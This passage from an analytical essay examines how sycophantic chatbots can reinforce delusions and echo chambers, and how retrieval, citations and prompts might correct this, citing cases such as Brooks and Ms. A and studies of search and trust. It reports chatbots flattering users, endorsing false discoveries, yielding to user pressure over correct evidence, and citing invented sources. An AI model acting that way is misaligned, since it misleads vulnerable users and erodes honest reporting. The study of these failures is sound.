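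Much of this looks like an epistemic bubble. Brooks sought outside opinions and changed his mind soon after he got a clear one. The experts he contacted didn't answer, so he never had the chance to disbelieve them. A short reply from a mathematician in the first week might have spared him the next two weeks.

But Brooks also took his doubts about ChatGPT to ChatGPT itself more than 50 times, which suggests that he trusted it far more than its record justified. ChatGPT presented the lack of a response as support for the discovery, which worked much like evidential preemption. If a mathematician had written back in the third week to say the discovery was nonsense, Brooks might have taken the letter as part of a cover-up. We can't tell how he would have treated an expert's refutation, because the outside source that convinced him was another chatbot. Like the conspiracy experiments, his case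 shows that a person can accept a refutation from an AI.

Gemini's advantage may have been that it was starting a new conversation. When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Claude continue the original conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that, in the logs, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence on its later ones. A new conversation removes those messages unless stored memories carry them over.

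Dana could try this by asking a chatbot with no memory of her to assess the formula, without saying it is hers. Criticism would be more informative than praise, since the new chatbot may flatter her too.

### When evidence is not enough

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who recovered in a different way. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis. She had gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant when she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she was not crazy.

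Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics, and she went home after seven days without delusions. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. Medication worked again, this time within three days.

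A lack of information can't explain much of this. Ms. A had worked with language models and understood how they work, and the chatbot had told her that her brother's consciousness could not be downloaded. Excessive trust in the chatbot doesn't explain the relapse well either. ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. By then she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Her belief about her brother came back even though she had turned against the chatbot that first supported it.

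Her sleep, medication and stimulant use all changed at about the same times as her chatbot use, so the case can't show how much each mattered. In UCSF's account of the case, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who helped to document it, gives three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy use could be a symptom of the illness, cause it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an existing vulnerability worse. Sarma compares the first to a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers don't cause the mania, and preventing them wouldn't cure it.

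Chatbots told both Brooks and Ms. A that they weren't crazy, but an outside opinion was enough to bring only one of them back. A user who has stopped sleeping should see a doctor first and can read the seismologist's paper afterward.

### Starting again

Nguyen thinks people in echo chambers are stuck because of the order in which they encountered the evidence. He imagines a teenager whose family and school belong to an echo chamber. When the teenager finally meets outsiders, the teenager judges them by what the insiders taught. Even if the teenager is curious and diligent, investigating more may make them more mistaken. If they had encountered the same evidence in a different order, they would probably have rejected the echo chamber.

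Nguyen proposes a "social epistemic reboot" as the way out. The teenager would suspend all their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again, giving every source the same tentative trust. Descartes also wanted to start afresh but would accept only what was certain, whereas Nguyen lets people rely on what others tell them, because nobody can learn much otherwise. He concedes that a reboot may be psychologically impossible and that someone inside an echo chamber has little reason to attempt one.

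Dana should find it easier to come back than the teenager. She lived for decades before she started using the assistant, so she has older habits of trust to return to and only a few weeks of conversations to reconsider. Brooks's case suggests that a person's own doubts can also prompt them to reconsider, since he kept asking whether he was deluded, although he relied on the chatbot for the answer.

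Ignoring the order of the evidence would not be enough, though. In the earlier example, an ideal reasoner who considered all the reports together still had a credence of 0.82 after the seismologist had rejected the formula in two separate tests, because she took the assistant's praise at face value. Suppose she learns that the assistant praises 85 out of every 100 worthless formulas. The praise that raised her credence from 0.10 to 0.95 should then have raised it only to about 0.13, and the two rejections would lower it to below 0.04.

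Her trust in the seismologist also recovers, from 0.17 to 0.74, even though nobody has defended him, because his rejections are now what she would expect from a competent person. If she suspects that useless seismologists reject everything, she still gives up the formula, with her credence in it ending at about 0.08, but she remains unsure about seismologists, with a trust of 0.41.

This suggests trying to lower Dana's trust in the assistant rather than raise her trust in seismologists. Her sister could help her make up a formula from random numbers and show it to the assistant. If the assistant calls that one striking too, Dana has reason to doubt its earlier praise. Gemini's remark to Brooks about convincing false stories may have worked this way, and so may the notice in the conspiracy experiments telling people that the AI had misled them. General warnings are less promising, since labels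 saying that a chatbot might flatter people barely reduced its influence. Seeing the assistant praise a meaningless formula might do more, but the calculation assumes that Dana's confidence comes entirely from the praise, and a user with other reasons for confidence would change her mind less.

### A trusted outsider

Nguyen's real example of an escape is Derek Black, who grew up as the son of a neo-Nazi and became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. Almost everyone at college shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Stevenson was unfailingly kind to him and slowly earned his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his picture of the world, from Arabic literature to the mainstream news. Nguyen thinks the turning point was that Black came to trust an outsider, but he doesn't claim to know how to build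 such trust reliably. One success also can't show how often such friendships fail.

A trusted person can help without being an expert. Dana's sister can't test the formula, but she can find out whether the seismologist is honest and has judged amateurs' ideas fairly. If that raises Dana's trust in him from 0.50 to 0.90, his first rejection lowers her confidence in the formula from 0.95 to 0.76 instead of 0.89. Her sister wouldn't have to argue about earthquakes, which may also be easier on the relationship.

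Friends and relatives also notice things that never appear in a chat, and they can step in, as a third party did in the case Cheng and Song described. Pierre and colleagues worry that agreeable chatbots may draw users away from the people who would challenge them, and they consider talking to a chatbot to the exclusion of other people a warning sign.

Relatives can also share the mistaken belief. In *Just the Facts*, the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most still lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than controls after talking to the AI. Social support therefore didn't prevent the belief from weakening, at least during a few minutes away from the supporters.

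The evidence for peer support is weaker. The support group members in the severe chat logs had mostly turned against the chatbot before they joined, so their cases can't show that a group would persuade someone who still believes. A fair test would start with users in the middle of an episode and compare the effect of the same refutation from an expert, a former believer, a relative or a chatbot with no memory of the user's earlier chats. It would also have to record sleep and medication, because changes in either could explain a recovery.

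## What retrieval and citations can and cannot repair

A search tool could show Dana the seismologist's paper without her sister's help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web and attach links to their answers. But the software goes through several steps between receiving Dana's question and displaying an answer, and it can omit the paper at any of them.

### One question, step by step

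Dana writes that her formula has caught another earthquake, and asks what else supports a link between the moon, well levels and earthquakes. The software first has to decide whether to search. It may answer without searching, since three weeks of conversation already contain plenty of material for a reply, but it then risks repeating an earlier error. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) retested four downloadable models on research questions they had answered wrongly, with each model's own wrong answer placed in the conversation. When a model had no documents and gave a definite answer, it repeated the error 84% of the time if the error was worded tentatively and 95% of the time if it was worded confidently.

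If the software does search, the conversation can shape the query. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) describes a search tool in which a language model condensed the user's message and the recent conversation into a short search phrase. This helps with a follow-up like "what about Friday?", but in Dana's case it could turn three weeks of shared assumptions into a search for "evidence lunar tidal stress well level earthquake prediction". A search for "can anyone predict earthquakes" would bring back very different pages.

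The tool then ranks what it finds. Allu and Kagan's version converted the query and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and put the closest matches first. But a close match can be a bad source. A blog post by another enthusiast, written in the same vocabulary as Dana's question, could easily outrank a paper about forecasting skill and declustered catalogues. Fetching more results doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20, the share of answer-containing pages that their two search agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error from −5 to 6.

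Retrieval can miss decisive evidence partly because a model chooses which pages to open from titles and short previews. When the agents searched on their own, they opened a source with the decisive evidence in 8% to 32% of runs. Even when the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results, they did so in only 36% to 46% of runs. The software also cut each opened page to 6,000 characters, about two printed pages, so a result near the end of a long paper might never have reached the model.

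Placing the decisive passage directly in the model's context worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51 points for one agent and 22 for the other, compared with an unhelpful passage. But in 19 of 51 runs, the weaker agent kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

Next, the model writes a summary, which can mention contrary evidence and still leave a one-sided impression. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, showed people ChatGPT's answers to slanted queries like "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but readers' opinions still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which query had produced the answer. The same happened with gas prices and crime rates. Similarly, Dana's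 assistant might write five paragraphs about tides and then describe the seismologist's test accurately, but in only one sentence.

Asking a chatbot for sources can add citations but doesn't much change the kinds of sources it cites. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, adding "List your Sources." to a question raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9, and ChatGPT accounted for nearly all of the increase. The share of government and public sources rose by 2.1 percentage points and that of academic sources by 0.8.

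The links may also fail to support the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which chatbots misrepresented real sources and invented others. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models told to cite their sources did so in 85% to 98% of answers, but a model's citation rate was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

Finally, Dana would have to open the link. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of some Google results. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with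 a summary (26% versus 16%). These are correlations, but they held after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query.

Even people asked to check answers seldom look at the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, and students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny and the assistants date from July 2025, but the result agrees with the Google data. Dana will probably learn about the seismologist's paper from the assistant's summary or not at all, so an accurate summary would help her more than an extra link.

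### Searching by conversation

Conversation may itself make people's searches more one-sided. In an early experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, using an ordinary search page, a GPT-4 chatbot, or the same chatbot with references. All three tools drew on the same mixed collection of 47 documents. With the search page, queries that favoured the user's existing opinion outnumbered those against it by only 1.5 percentage points. With the chatbots, the difference was 15 to 16 points, and references had no effect on it.

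Participants' opinions did not change significantly, and their later essays were equally one-sided whichever tool they had used. Participants then read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, people who had used the search page trusted the supporting article 0.35 points more than the opposing one. Among people who had used the chatbot with references, the difference was 0.89 points.

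That looks like a small step towards an echo chamber after about twenty minutes with a tool designed to be neutral. But rating an article as trustworthy can mean only that you believe what it says, and these participants were judging articles, not classes of people. The researchers also reported only the difference between the two ratings for each tool, so chatbot users may have trusted the article that supported their view more without trusting the one that opposed it any less. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made their queries even more one-sided.

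Most people who search narrowly don't seem to be avoiding the other side. Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who believed that a food was healthy tended to search for its benefits, and people who doubted it tended to search for its risks, though the correlation was modest (0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed. When the researchers assigned search terms at random, the results moved people's beliefs in the direction of the terms. A second search did not help, presumably because people worded it similarly. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search cut the difference in belief between the two groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

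This is what an epistemic bubble would look like. The users are curious and believe what they find, but their own wording determines what they find. Batista and Griffiths describe such wording as a filter on existing documents. A sycophantic chatbot can add a further slant in its reply.

Studies of ordinary search engines have found mixed effects on false beliefs. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched for more about a false or misleading news story became 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate it as true. Searching also made them 7.2 points more likely to recognise a true story. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching reduced false beliefs on average, with the largest reduction among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for supporting evidence. Yet searching also made participants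 feel more negative about South Korea and about Zainichi Koreans, the Korean minority in Japan. If Dana reacted similarly, a search could weaken her belief in her formula but also worsen her opinion of seismologists.

In the newest experiment, Allu and Kagan studied event listings, not beliefs. They asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a concert, show or game from several thousand real events, with a chance of winning a ticket. Participants used menus and a search box, a chatbot that retrieved events from the same list, or both.

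| What participants did | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not on the list | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

People with only the chatbot valued their choice less than people who had both the chatbot and the menus, but the difference between the chatbot-only and menu-only groups was not statistically significant. Newer GPT models did no better than an older one. Allu and Kagan call the narrow searching an "echo chamber", but in Nguyen's terms it is a bubble. Participants missed events such as basketball because the chatbot's blank text box didn't show them what was on the list, not because anyone had turned them against those events.

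The same might be true of evidence. If Dana's assistant displayed headings such as "tests that found a link", "tests that found none" and "past predictions that failed" beside its answer, she would at least see that the last two kinds of evidence existed. This is a guess, because people choosing a night out have no belief to defend.

### When the user disputes the document

Suppose the search puts the seismologist's test in the assistant's context. Dana says she is certain her formula is right and asks the assistant to confirm it. Pagadala and colleagues tested a similar situation in their main experiment. They gave the four models passages containing the right answer and varied the earlier conversation. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

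| Model | No wrong answer in the conversation | Assistant had stated a wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models nearly always followed the document over their own earlier error, so retrieval can stop a chatbot from repeating its own mistakes, at least on questions with a short factual answer. Pressure from the user did more harm, and how much depended heavily on the model. Nemotron repeated the user's error in almost half of its answers, even though it had been given the correct passage. When pressure made gpt-oss abandon a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's error. If Dana's assistant had said that it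 couldn't confirm her claim, she would have learned less than she could have, but she wouldn't have received another endorsement of it.

The documents had this effect only when they contained the answer. When the researchers supplied pages that were on the right topic but didn't settle the question, models that gave a definite answer repeated a confidently stated error 82% of the time. Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but when it contained a confident wrong answer, Gemma repeated that answer on 160 of them. With only a few general articles about tides, Dana's assistant could be just as ready to endorse her formula, and could list those articles as references.

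Her question is also harder than the ones in the experiment, whose answers a model could copy from a passage. The seismologist's result bears on her formula only through an argument about chance and independent data, so an assistant inclined to agree with her can explain it away more easily. But all four models are small enough for outsiders to download and run, and the best commercial assistants may be harder to sway.

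Users can supply documents too. In an experiment by Fanous and colleagues that Iyer summarises, models were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the user's objection included citations. The evidence is mixed, because in the medical study described earlier, fake sources had this effect in a single message but not over a longer exchange. But Dana may well have links to offer, since she has been collecting them in her own searches for weeks.

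If Shapira and colleagues are right that sycophantic models give too much weight to what the user says, retrieving a document doesn't correct this. Dana's claim will still decide the answer whenever the document is weak or ambiguous.

### What a citation does to trust

People trust an answer more when it comes with citations, even if they never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked and rated how much they trusted each reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than real ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

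Participants checked the citations on just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976). Checking meant only hovering the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, but that was enough to expose many of the random links. When people checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). They may have checked because they were already suspicious, so checking didn't necessarily cause the lower trust.

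In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links raised trust in the AI's answers about as much when they were invalid or invented as when they were sound. The effect was larger for people with less education. Those who trusted the AI more clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, whereas in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking was associated with lower trust. This difference may arise because people hover over a link when they doubt the answer and click on it when they want to read more.

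Either way, Dana should treat the presence of a citation as almost no evidence that an answer is right. If an assistant attaches links to 98% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, a link doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. Participants in both experiments responded as if it made a right answer more likely.

A citation probably makes an answer more credible only to users who still trust outside sources. If Dana thought that every seismologist was protecting the profession, a link to a seismology journal shouldn't make her trust an answer more. Links reliably increase people's trust in answers, which suggests that most users are not in an echo chamber. Li and Aral found another sign of this. On average, participants trusted identical information less when they thought AI had produced it than when they thought it came from ordinary search, though the gap was smaller among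 people who used AI often.

For someone in Dana's position, though, citations could make things worse. Each link she doesn't open raises her trust in the assistant a little, but not her trust in the seismologist it cites. She could come to feel she has read the literature when she has only read the assistant's account of it.

### Repairs for three failures

The remedy depends on where the evidence was lost. If the assistant never retrieved the seismologist's paper, it needs better search. A developer can test for this by pasting the paper into the conversation. If the assistant then gives a sound answer, the fault was in the search or the choice of pages. The obvious changes are to search automatically when a user makes a checkable claim and to leave the user's opinion out of the query. Pagadala and colleagues got large gains by delivering the right passage directly, which shows how much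 improved retrieval could help, but they knew in advance which passage to deliver.

If the assistant retrieved only papers that suit Dana, it needs broader results. Leung and Urminsky built prototypes that provide them. One search engine alternated results for the user's own query with results for a neutral one. Another prototype, a chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives, was tested on 793 people who asked how age affects mental abilities. Its users ended up 0.58 points more positive about older minds than users of a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant answer. They also rated its answers as just as useful and relevant, so developers may be able to broaden answers without making users less satisfied.

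These experiments show that broader results change beliefs, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate. Presenting both sides can also mislead. If forty tests of earthquake formulas had failed and one enthusiast's blog reported a success, a list of pros and cons would make the question look open. Dana needs a sample that reflects the weight of the evidence, and programming a system to find one is harder than programming it to present both sides.

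The assistant or Dana can also dismiss evidence that does reach the conversation. If the assistant explains the paper away, its behaviour needs to change, and a short instruction can help a lot. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite agreement. With no special instruction, the replies averaged 2.21 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 5. A paragraph telling the model to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises lowered the average to 1.16, while an elaborate procedure with explicit reasoning steps lowered it only to 1.42. The improvement was largest where users demanded praise for their intelligence, from 3.27 to 1.28.

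Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both a tested model and the main scorer, and the human raters who checked the scores included Keough and three relatives. Scoring errors alone probably don't explain a drop of that size, but we can't tell from these prompts whether the instruction also makes a model contradict people who are right. The test also didn't involve retrieval, so it is only indirect evidence of how an assistant would handle the seismologist's paper.

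In Keough's test, sycophancy rose sharply from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, and the best version of Gemini 3.0 only returned to the level of the best 2.0 model (1.42 versus 1.43). Judging roughly from these results, an instruction that any user can type reduced sycophancy more than Google's two generations of development did.

Making disagreement the default would have a drawback, since users in the earlier experiment trusted and respected the accuracy-first chatbot less. Showing uncertainty can also reduce trust. When Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI's answers to show how confident the model was, people trusted the answers less, even when the colouring signalled high confidence. A company that wants loyal users may see that as a reason to leave the colours out. But Dana trusts her assistant far too much, so she would be better off trusting it a little less.

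If Dana is the one who dismisses the paper, retrieving more refutations won't help much. The assistant could instead search for cases in which seismologists accepted an amateur's idea. It could also download a public earthquake catalogue and run her formula in front of her on dates she hasn't used. If the formula fails, she might accept that result from the assistant when she would reject it from a seismologist. This would correct the formula by relying on her greater trust in the assistant than in seismologists, and that difference would remain when she has her next theory.

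In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions. A break may help someone who has stopped sleeping, but it doesn't supply missing evidence, and when Dana returns, the conversation still contains three weeks of praise. Periodically repeating an instruction like Keough's to the model might be more useful. Keough tested separate prompts, so the results don't show whether the instruction would still work after a thousand messages. To find out, researchers could replay transcripts of real delusional spirals, as *DelusionEval* does, add a sound refutation partway through, and compare the model's responses with and without the repeated instruction.
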